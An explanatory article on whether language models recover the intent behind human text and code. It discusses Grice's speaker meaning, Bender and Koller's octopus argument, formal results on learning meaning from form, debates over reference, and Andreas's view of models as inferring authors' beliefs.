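# Whether language models interpret the intent behind human text and code

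## Intent, literal meaning and what a model is given

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns from text and program code. People wrote most of this material for a reason, such as informing a reader or getting a computer to sort a list, but the model isn't given that reason unless the writer stated it. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model can still recover what a writer or programmer meant, as distinct from what the words literally mean or what the program does. Some of that disagreement is about facts, and some comes from using "meaning" and "understanding" in several senses.

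### What words mean and what a speaker means by them

The usual starting point is the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished what a sign means in general from what a person means by it on a particular occasion, which is called speaker meaning. The literal meaning of words is what they mean by the conventions of the language, whoever uses them. Grice was inclined to think speaker meaning was the more basic of the two, though he knew this was controversial.

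What a speaker means often differs from the literal meaning of the words, even in ordinary talk. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagined a driver standing beside a stranded car who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." Literally, this is only about where a garage is, but the driver also takes the passer-by to mean that the garage is open, or may well be, and has petrol to sell. Grice called something that a speaker conveys in this way without saying it an "implicature". The driver can work it out because he assumes that the passer-by is trying to be helpful, and the remark would be no help if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. Grice called this assumption the cooperative principle, which holds that people generally contribute to a conversation what its purpose requires at that point. A speaker can also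 easily withdraw an implicature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) points out, the speaker can add "but I don't know whether it is open" without contradicting himself, whereas he would contradict himself if he withdrew something that follows logically from his words.

Grice listed what a hearer relies on to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words, the things they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context of the remark, other background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this available to them. Only the conventional meaning is in the words themselves. The context is everything beyond the current utterance that bears on its interpretation, such as the earlier conversation and the empty tank. Background knowledge is what the hearer already knows, in this case that garages sell petrol. Grice allowed that, even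 with all of this, several suppositions might each make sense of a remark, and that what the speaker implicated is then indeterminate to that extent.

Grice also distinguished communicating something from merely causing somebody to believe it. On his account, a speaker who communicates intends to produce a belief in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends the recognition to help produce the belief. In his example, a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would have made Mr X just as suspicious if he had found it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises the man's intention. If the man draws the scene instead, the drawing will persuade Mr X of nothing unless he thinks the man is telling him something and not just doodling. Grice thought that the man means something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

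Philosophers have found exceptions to this condition. In one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Rachel asks for an acquaintance's name and Roger says "Rose". The name jogs her memory, so she doesn't need to reason from Roger's intention to the answer. The condition may well be too strong as a definition, but interpreting somebody still involves working out what that person was trying to get across, and this is the idea that matters for language models.

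Interpreting what a writer meant is a narrower task than working out facts about the writer. Grice contrasted speaker meaning with the sense in which spots mean measles, where one thing is evidence of another. Writing contains plenty of such evidence. A page full of typing errors may show that the writer was in a hurry, but the writer was not using the errors to say so. A model that detects the hurry has learned something about the writer without interpreting anything the writer meant to say.

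The word "intent" covers both what a person means to convey and what the person means to bring about by conveying it, and a reader can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose the passer-by wants the stranded car gone because it is blocking his gate. The driver can understand him to mean that the garage is open without ever guessing about the gate. Grice excluded such further effects from speaker meaning. On his account, if I give a man information to get him to do something, what I want him to do is not part of what my words meant. Purposes are still good evidence of meaning. In Grice's example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire plainly does not want a bicycle pump.

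### The same distinctions in code

Here is a small function in the programming language Python:

```
def last_three(xs):
    return xs[-2:]
```

Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so this function returns the last two items. Given the list 10, 20, 30, 40, it returns 30, 40. Its name suggests it should return three items, so it is unclear what its author meant it to do.

The programmer most likely wanted three items and typed the wrong digit, in which case the body is wrong. But the function may once have returned three items, and somebody may have later cut it to two for a good reason and forgotten to change the name. In that case the name is wrong, and a helpful reader who changes the 2 to a 3 will break a working program. The code is identical either way, so choosing between these explanations takes some idea of how often programmers make each kind of mistake.

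Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, say that the difference between conventional meaning and speaker meaning matters less for programming languages than for natural languages, because programming languages are designed to be unambiguous. That is right about what a program does, since the computer will return two items from `last_three` every time. But the rules of Python do not determine what the author wanted.

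Such mismatches also turn up in working code. *Jupyter* notebooks are documents that mix code with text and results, and *Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes a notebook method named `play_separated_track`. A reader would expect it to play audio, but it returns an array of data. Software researchers call faults like this linguistic antipatterns, and *IDEAL* (2021) presents a tool for detecting them. According to the paper, they lead programmers to misread code, and finding them by hand is tedious and requires understanding the whole system.

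When somebody asks for a change to a program, the request is a fourth thing to keep track of, besides a function's behaviour, its name and its author's intent. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands, to plot the last three days of temperatures using `last_three`. The sensor takes two readings a day, so the user needs six readings, although that number doesn't appear in the request. The function's name describes three readings, its body returns two, and its author may have meant either.

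Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and shows that even a short request can create one. In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically write the version that keeps one copy, so a user who wanted the other version gets a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the result depends on.

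Formal notations let users state more exactly what they want, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches their intent. Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri says only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

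A user's intent may not correspond to one definite program. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) notes that there are usually many ways to achieve what a user wants, and that a program may do things the user never asked for but finds acceptable. More than one interpretation of a request can therefore be right.

### What a language model receives

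*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$. Each $x$ is a token, which is a word or part of one, and the formula gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the network processes enormous amounts of text and code. At each point, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable.

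When the training data contain `last_three`, the training procedure rewards the model for predicting the 2 that follows `return xs[-`, even if the author wanted a 3. The model receives only strings and, as Andreas says, has no direct evidence of the internal states of the people who produced them. A comment or a test beside the function may indicate what the author intended, but these are also strings that somebody wrote, and they may be as out of date as the name. The model is also trained on many other files, and in most of them a function with this name presumably does return three items. A well-trained model may therefore predict a 3 here, even though the file contains a 2. That prediction could be described equally well as recognizing the intention behind the slip or as having learned which digits tend to follow which names.

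In post-training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between competing answers, or on rewards for completing a task, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This adds information that ordinary text lacks, since a person's preference often depends on whether an answer did what they wanted. But the model receives that information as an example or a score, and a score conveys little of what the person had in mind. The chat assistants and coding agents in common use have been post-trained, so an argument about systems that learn from text alone does not automatically apply to them.

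### Three claims and the main positions

Suppose someone asks a model to repair `last_three`. The model changes the 2 to a 3, and the author confirms that she wanted this all along. One could then make three different claims about the model.

The most modest claim is that the model gave the right interpretation, meaning that its output fits what the person meant. Researchers can test this if they have a stand-in for the intent, such as the person's own account, the judgement of other readers, or tests that the model has not seen. No stand-in is perfect. Grice noticed that when we ask people afterwards what they meant, their answer is occasionally more like a decision about how to take their words than a memory.

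A further claim is that the model represents the intent internally. As a network processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, which may carry information about what the author wanted. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. If a probe could distinguish, in functions it had not seen before, between those where the author had mistyped the body and those where the author had left an old name in place, the activations would contain that information, but the model might not use it. Researchers can check whether it does by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

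Another claim is that the model understands what the author meant in the way a colleague might. People disagree about what understanding requires as well as what models do, so an experiment may convince only one side.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The model might change the 2 to a 3 only because 3 is the usual digit after that name. A probe might find the intended behaviour in a model's activations even though the model goes on to copy the error. Bender and Koller criticise a Google blog post for saying that BERT, a language model used in Google's search engine, could "understand the intent behind your search". Better search results would be some evidence that BERT helps to interpret queries correctly, but they would not establish that it understands anything.

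Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form, the observable string of characters or words, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. Andreas holds that a model predicting text sometimes infers, approximately and in part, the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. One view of understanding is that it consists only of interpreting people reliably and flexibly, while the opposing view is that it requires something more, such as contact with the world the words are about. Another position is that background competence is decisive, because a reader who does not know a subject cannot tell its practitioners' mistakes from their intentions. It is also possible to think that models infer intent fairly well but often fail to act on it.

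## The view that text alone cannot teach intent

Bender and Koller made the best-known argument that language models cannot learn what people mean. Researchers remain divided about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

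### The argument from form

The argument runs as follows.

1. Meaning is the relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, where $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains every pair $(e, i)$ in which somebody can use $e$ to evoke $i$. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!", a bank account, or an imaginary world in the speaker's mind.
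3. A language model learns only from form.
4. Form alone does not carry enough signal for a system to learn how form relates to something outside language.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller use a working definition of meaning, which they made as general as they could. Their claim that language models learn only from form is true by definition, because they reserve the term "language model" for systems that learn only by predicting strings. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about signal.

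Bender and Koller support this view partly by arguing that hearers, much as in Grice's account, rely on the situation as well as the conventional meaning of the words. If a woman says a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", the hearer has to work out that she means a pose with one hand inside the coat. A system that has only received text lacks the situation, and Bender and Koller say it lacks the conventional meanings too. Their claim is therefore much stronger than saying that models miss hints and implicatures.

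They illustrate it with a story derived from John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus called O taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

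O handles small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B often said in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has nothing useful to say, and A would notice the deception if she survived.

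Bender and Koller also apply their argument to the programming language Java. Suppose we train a model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but give it no compiler and no examples of what any program returns for a given input. Then we ask it to run a program and tell us the output. Bender and Koller admit that this test is ridiculous, and say that this is their point, because the training data leave out exactly what the test requires. If a model could not learn from code alone that `last_three` returns two items, it could hardly learn that the programmer wanted three.

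Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Children seem to learn words largely by paying attention to the same things as another person. This is good evidence about children, but a system that reads billions of words need not learn the same way.

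### What assertions in code can teach

Code on GitHub contains a little more information than the Java case allows, because programmers also write tests, with lines such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. An assertion like this stops the program with an error unless the two sides are equal. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to hold, so a system that read enough of them might work out what the rest of the code does. Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret tests, which would give it something beyond form.

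Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether assertions would be enough even with an unlimited supply of them. They write $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ for the value that an expression $e$ has in the surrounding text $\kappa$, in a language $L$. The learner never sees these values. It can only put questions to an "oracle", an idealised source of correct answers, which reports whether two expressions have the same value in the same surroundings:

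$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is generous, since a real model has only the assertions that programmers happened to write. The learner uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then takes two representations and the surrounding text and decides whether the expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues say that the learner can "emulate" a class of languages if some such pair of procedures decides correctly for every language in the class, every pair of valid expressions and every surrounding text. Emulation requires less than meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because a learner could know that `2+2` and `4` are equal without knowing what it is to have four coconuts.

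Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression in it has the same value wherever it validly occurs, as `2+6` does in ordinary arithmetic. Their first theorem is that a learner can emulate these languages. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that the oracle reports as equal to the expression, and uses that string's position to represent the expression. The search always ends, because the expression is itself in the list. Expressions with equal values get the same position, so the learner can tell whether two expressions are equal by comparing their positions. This procedure is impractical, but the proof shows that comparisons between strings are sometimes enough to emulate a language.

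Strong transparency excludes variables, however, since `x` can be 2 in one program and 7 in another, and practical programs are full of variables. The second theorem concerns a class of languages whose programs look like this:

```
def leq() -> bool:
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has an ordinary number in place of `n`. `M` is fixed for each language but hidden from the learner, and it may be any natural number or infinity. The learner must represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second procedure can tell when the two are equal.

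Suppose `M` is infinite. Then the oracle answers "equal" every time the learner asks. The learner has to stop asking at some point, so suppose the largest `n` it tried was 1,000. It would have received the same answers if `M` had been 1,001, so it builds the same representations in both cases. But when `n` is 5,000, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 1,001. The second procedure must get one of these cases wrong. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem occurs at larger numbers.

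Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's claim that assertions need not provide enough signal, and for perfect emulation it does. But the proof doesn't depend on the learner being a machine. A human programmer who had only the oracle's answers would fail in the same way. The proof also requires the learner to make no mistakes and puts no limit on the size of `n`. If there is a limit, as the paper notes, the learner can find out what it needs about `M` by repeatedly halving the range, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the limit. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that gets nearly all realistic programs right.

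The paper proves nothing about natural languages, though it suggests they would be harder. It adds that the second theorem would still hold if the oracle disclosed information about speakers' intents. This makes the result more general, but it also shows how high the standard for learning a language is, since a learner could ask endless questions about what people meant, get truthful answers, and still not count as having learned the language.

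Real assertions also differ from the oracle because they record what a programmer expected the code to do, even when it does something else. Suppose a test file contains the line `assert last_three([10, 20, 30, 40]) == [20, 30, 40]`, but the function returns only 30 and 40. The oracle would report that the two sides are unequal. The assertion is better evidence that somebody wanted three items than anything in the function itself. When a program has a bug, the failing assertions are often the best guide to what its author intended.

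### Whether the training data contain only form

The dispute is about whether the strings a text-only model is trained on carry usable information about the purposes people wrote them for. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that text holds clues to how people's concepts are related because those concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity causes the movement. They also cite a mathematical result that measurements of one dimension are sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions. They give the further example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the structure of proteins. It was never given a zinc ion, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

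Bender and Koller grant that the islanders' messages are a "projection" of their intents, and that whatever O learns is a reflection of those intents. But they deny that O can work back from the messages to the intents, since it cannot form and test hypotheses about them. This position is more modest than the slogan that the data contain only form, and it needs more argument than they give it. A model that predicts text gets a test of sorts at every token. If a writer's intent makes some continuations more likely than others, a model that keeps track of that intent will predict better.

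The examples from physics and biology show that a system can sometimes recover a hidden cause from its effects, but they don't establish that this works for intent. Whether a system can do so depends on whether different causes leave different traces. A mistyped digit and an out-of-date name might each explain `last_three`, for example, and neither a machine nor a person could tell which from the function alone. The sceptical argument is sound for cases like that. But the conclusion that a model can learn nothing about intent from text follows only if all cases are like that, and neither the octopus nor the Java case shows that they are.

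Bender and Koller also argue that no amount of text would be enough, because people constantly form new intents and O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that has learned general patterns doesn't need a stored reply for each message. Bender and Koller accept that O generalises when it treats mangos and nails like coconuts and ropes. They expect these generalisations to be too crude to help, which is a prediction about how well such systems will perform.

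### Whether the octopus would still fail

At the time, the prediction seemed likely to hold. When Bender and Koller typed a version of the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

It looks much less safe now. By 2022, Piantadosi and Hill could cite models that wrote coherent stories, answered factual questions and solved quantitative problems, and current chat assistants give sensible advice when asked the bear question. Sahlgren and Carlsson had already suggested why the original octopus was a poor guide in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021). They agree that O could not get beyond the islanders' affairs if it had heard only their chat. But if O had also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years, it would have come across a great deal about bears and sticks, and they think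 it could realistically give a reasonably creative answer. Bender and Koller cannot easily object that this changes the example, because they hold that the quantity of text is irrelevant.

Today's assistants are not a clean test of whether text alone can teach intent, because their developers have trained them on more than text. Even so, the story is no longer a good reason to expect a system trained on a wide range of text to be useless in an emergency.

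Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and that it would therefore fail a sufficiently sensitive test. A text-only system that passed every such test would refute the prediction, but someone could still defend the claim about meaning by saying that the test had not required meaning. Their own discussion of translation uses similar reasoning. Some systems learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems ever matched those that learn from translated examples, the surprising consequence might be that accurate translation does not require understanding.

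One can always defend the thesis this way, but each such defence leaves it with fewer implications for what models will do. If accurate translation and good advice about bears don't require meaning, then the claim that text cannot teach meaning is no reason to expect a model to misread a request. Of the three claims distinguished in the last section, success at such tasks would count against the claim that text cannot teach a model to give right interpretations. The claim that such a model does not understand would survive, but it would need support other than the octopus's mistakes.

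O would still fail some tests. If it were shown a coconut and a mango, it would not know which was which. Sahlgren and Carlsson accept this, and also that no language model can by itself act on an instruction to do a backflip, but they deny that these are failures to understand language as such.

### Whether the argument is only about reference

Several critics think the octopus lacks only reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, such as "coconut" and coconuts. Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that "understanding" covers a family of different abilities. For example, when somebody carrying a heavy load towards a closed door calls out "door!", one listener might be able to use the word in sentences, another might be able to point to the door, and another might grasp that the speaker wants help. Sahlgren and Carlsson think text-only models learn how words relate to each other,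 and that Bender and Koller are mistaken to treat understanding as a single thing that such models lack.

Piantadosi and Hill go further and deny that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no obvious object to point at, and we understand "aphid-sized accordion" although presumably none exist. In their most developed example, a country could issue postage stamps that were made of glass, too small to see, or only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps because of how they relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and a model can learn many of those relations from text. The octopus has part of what we know about coconuts but lacks other parts, such as what they look like.

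This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that words mean nothing without objects to point at, but it is less clear that Bender and Koller think so. They define meaning by communicative intent and say explicitly that intents can be about abstract or hypothetical worlds, so their definition can cover "justice" and imaginary accordions without much difficulty. A listener also can't tell that a particular speaker wants help now just from knowing how "door" relates to "open" and "carry". Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that models in 2022 still lacked, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words. They do argue that models probably have communicative intentions of a kind, because their internal states carry meaning and perhaps a form of planning, but that is a separate question from whether a model can tell what somebody else meant.

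Conceptual role also suggests how a system trained on text could represent the world. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a text-trained model's representations of colour words were related to one another in roughly the same way as the colours themselves. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus argument is most persuasive if a representation can be about something in the world only through causal or informational links to it. Some philosophers think that shared structure could provide the connection instead. If they are right, a system might represent parts of the world without ever having had contact with them.

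Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend a different account of how words refer, drawing on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In their example, a student called Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence he has read, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he still says something false about Peano, so his "Peano" must refer to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

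On the externalist account, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. He doesn't need to have met Peano or have any substantial true beliefs about him. Language models receive strings with the same history, so their words may refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. They leave open both that question and whether a model can intend to use a word for whatever the community uses it for, a minimal intention that reference may require.

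Critics have focused on the speaker's intentions. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, thought a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as whoever they learned it from. Ostertag adds that history alone cannot explain why "water" refers to water and not to oxygen, since oxygen was also present whenever people used the word around water. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, conclude that a model's sentences have no literal meaning because such meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. Koch, by contrast, uses a Kripke-style causal theory to argue that models can use names and words for natural kinds with their usual reference.

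Baggio and Murphy (2024) give the fullest rejoinder to the externalist reply in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They say that the reply covers only a narrow class of words, mainly names and terms for natural kinds such as "water". The history of "democracy" does not clearly lead back to any object, and "here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom she has in mind. A model has no location in the relevant sense. More fundamentally, they hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, but they differ in what the reader infers about who produced them.

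Baggio and Murphy do not want to call a model's output meaningless, because then it could not be false either, and people need to be able to check what models write. They suggest that a model's text about electrons is "about" electrons in the sense that the same text would be if a person had written it, even though the model does not refer to anything. This seems a sensible way to allow fact-checking without settling what models are.

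The long debate over reference has limited bearing on the question of intent. Mandelkern and Linzen say in a note that they ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between form and meaning. Luke illustrates the difference, because he refers to Peano while being wrong about him. Similarly, a model's word "garage" might refer to garages even if the model missed what the passer-by in Grice's example was suggesting about a particular garage. Baggio and Murphy object that models cannot form communicative intentions, but they distinguish this from learning to model the intentions of others, which is the ability a reader needs.

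### Models that learn from more than text

Bender and Koller say that if developers add other kinds of data to the text, a system could conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". Developers now add several kinds, which differ in how much intent they represent.

Images help most with reference. In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller give a model a large amount of English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Models that learn from pictures paired with descriptions have that connection, and can tell a coconut from a mango. Sahlgren and Carlsson would call this visual understanding of language, though they hesitate to call it referential. This understanding does little to show what somebody wants when she mentions a coconut.

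The Java case left out the results of running programs. A model trained on those results can learn that `last_three` returns two items, but not how many its author wanted. Training a model to write code that passes tests goes a little further, because a test records what somebody expected the code to do. The model then learns about the programmer's intent as far as the tests capture it, but it also learns any mistakes in the tests.

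Human feedback is the closest of these to what Bender and Koller said was missing, though a preference between two answers provides much less information about intent than the shared attention of a parent and child. When the person judging the answers did not write the request, her preference reflects only her guess at what the writer meant.

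## The view that predicting text requires inferring its author

Andreas accepts that a language model receives only text, but he argues that predicting it well requires inferring something about the writer, because what people write next depends on what they believe and want. This argument is directly about intent, unlike most of the debate about reference.

### How the argument runs

Andreas borrows a model of action from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and forms intentions on the basis of both. Some of these intentions are communicative, which means that the person wants to pass on information so that somebody else will act in a way that serves the person's desires. Andreas describes a body of text as if it came about in three steps:

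$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

A randomly chosen writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. The writer forms an intention $I$ that fits them and produces an utterance $U$ that expresses $I$. The training data contain only $U$.

What the data leave out can still matter for prediction. Let $a$ stand for everything hidden about the writer. Then the rules of probability give

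$$p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})\; p(x_i \mid a, x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$$

Here $p(a \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ is the probability of each kind of writer given the text so far, and the other factor is the probability that such a writer continues with a particular token. The equation is true however a model makes its predictions. Andreas also suggests that networks trained on enough text come to compute something like the right-hand side, because that is a good way to estimate the left-hand side accurately.

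He gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and continues with "sentient". Hardly anybody believes this, so ordinary knowledge about vegetables helps little in predicting the rest of the sentence. A model will predict it better if it considers what else someone who does believe this is likely to believe.

Andreas claims that existing models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer, and of other people the text mentions. Andreas also claims that these representations drive the models' output in the way that a person's state of mind drives what they say.

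Neither claim implies that the model is an agent with intentions of its own. Andreas gave GPT-3 a prompt in which Pat, a physicist, was watching somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber, and GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Andreas wrote instead that Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. In Andreas's view, a model can simulate either version of Pat without being Pat. He says that in such contexts the model has beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's planning software does.

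### The toy encyclopedia

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of invented author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without giving it any author labels.

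The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but an article by an A-type author does not, so a model that predicts articles well has to keep track of the author's type, and the network did. When Andreas used it to generate new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe applied to the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of held-out articles. When he fixed the network's initial state at the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

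The probe may have done about as well as any reader could. Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and each token is a whole statement. Then the first five statements by an O-type author will all come from the same set with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$. This opening looks just like one by an A-type or B-type author, so a reader who makes the best guess will get it wrong. Since O-type authors write a third of the articles, even a perfect reader would misjudge 1 in 48, or about 2%.

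The experiment shows that training on prediction alone can lead a network to track and use a hidden fact about authors. But this fact was easy to learn. An author's type is the list of statements that author might write, so learning the type is almost the same task as learning to predict the text. The authors in the experiment also have no purpose in writing and only list things they believe, whereas real people, as Andreas points out, write to achieve something. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can infer beliefs than that it can infer intent.

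### Early evidence from real text

Andreas's main example of a communicative intention in real text comes from 2017, when Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They left out the star ratings, but the value of one of the network's 4,096 units predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was positive or negative. When they held the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

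The attitude a reviewer wants to convey is arguably part of what the reviewer means, but it is about the easiest part to detect, because favourable reviews use favourable words. Someone paid to praise trousers he dislikes may write the same review as a satisfied customer, and the unit would presumably take the same value for both.

Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the test questions, so the model must have been able to give better answers than it normally did. Describing the author's aims affected the model's answers, but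 42% were still untruthful with the professor prompt.

### A proof that text carries literal meaning

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that writers' habits leave enough evidence in text to recover one part of its meaning, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. For example, "Ann has at least two cats" entails "Ann has at least one cat".

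Their simplest theorem concerns speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$. Then

$$x \text{ entails } y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose speakers believe Ann has zero, one or two cats, with equal probability, and the language has only three sentences: "none", "at least one" and "at least two". We can ignore the marker that ends a text.

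| Cats the speaker believes Ann has | Sentences the speaker may say | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "none" | 1 |
| 1 | "at least one" | 1 |
| 2 | "at least one", "at least two" | 1/2 |

Only a speaker who believes in two cats ever says "at least two". The probability of meeting such a speaker is 1/3, and each of the speaker's two sentences then has probability 1/2, so

$$p(\text{two, one}) = \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{12} = p(\text{two, two})$$

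The two probabilities are equal, and "at least two" does entail "at least one". In the other direction, $p(\text{one, two})$ is again 1/12. But speakers who believe in one cat always repeat "at least one", which gives

$$p(\text{one, one}) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

These probabilities differ, and "at least one" does not entail "at least two". The general proof works the same way. Any situation in which $x$ is true and $y$ is false adds to $p(xx)$ but not to $p(xy)$, so the two can be equal only if no such situation exists.

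The example also shows what inferring an author's beliefs from a text involves. After reading "at least one", a good reader should think it twice as likely that the speaker believes there is one cat as that there are two, because a speaker who believed there were two would have said "at least two" half the time. This resembles an implicature, though these speakers choose their sentences at random and are not trying to suggest anything. The probability that the next sentence is also "at least one" is therefore 5/6. However, someone who had only counted pairs of sentences in a large collection of these texts would also get 5/6, without considering what any speaker believed.

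Real people do not pick true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore prove a second theorem about what they call Gricean speakers, who try to be informative and brief. If such a speaker has beliefs $w$ and has already said $x$, the probability of saying $y$ next is

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I_\ell(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)$$

where $I_\ell(y \mid x; w)$ is the information that $y$ gives a listener who has already heard $x$, $c(y)$ is the cost of saying $y$, such as its length, and $\alpha$ is the weight the speaker puts on informing the listener. For these speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

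$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\ \text{end})} = \frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\ \text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops. Each side compares saying $y$ with stopping. If $x$ entails $y$, then saying $y$ after $x$ tells the listener nothing, and neither does repeating $y$. In both cases the only difference between going on and stopping is the cost of $y$, so the ratios are the same.

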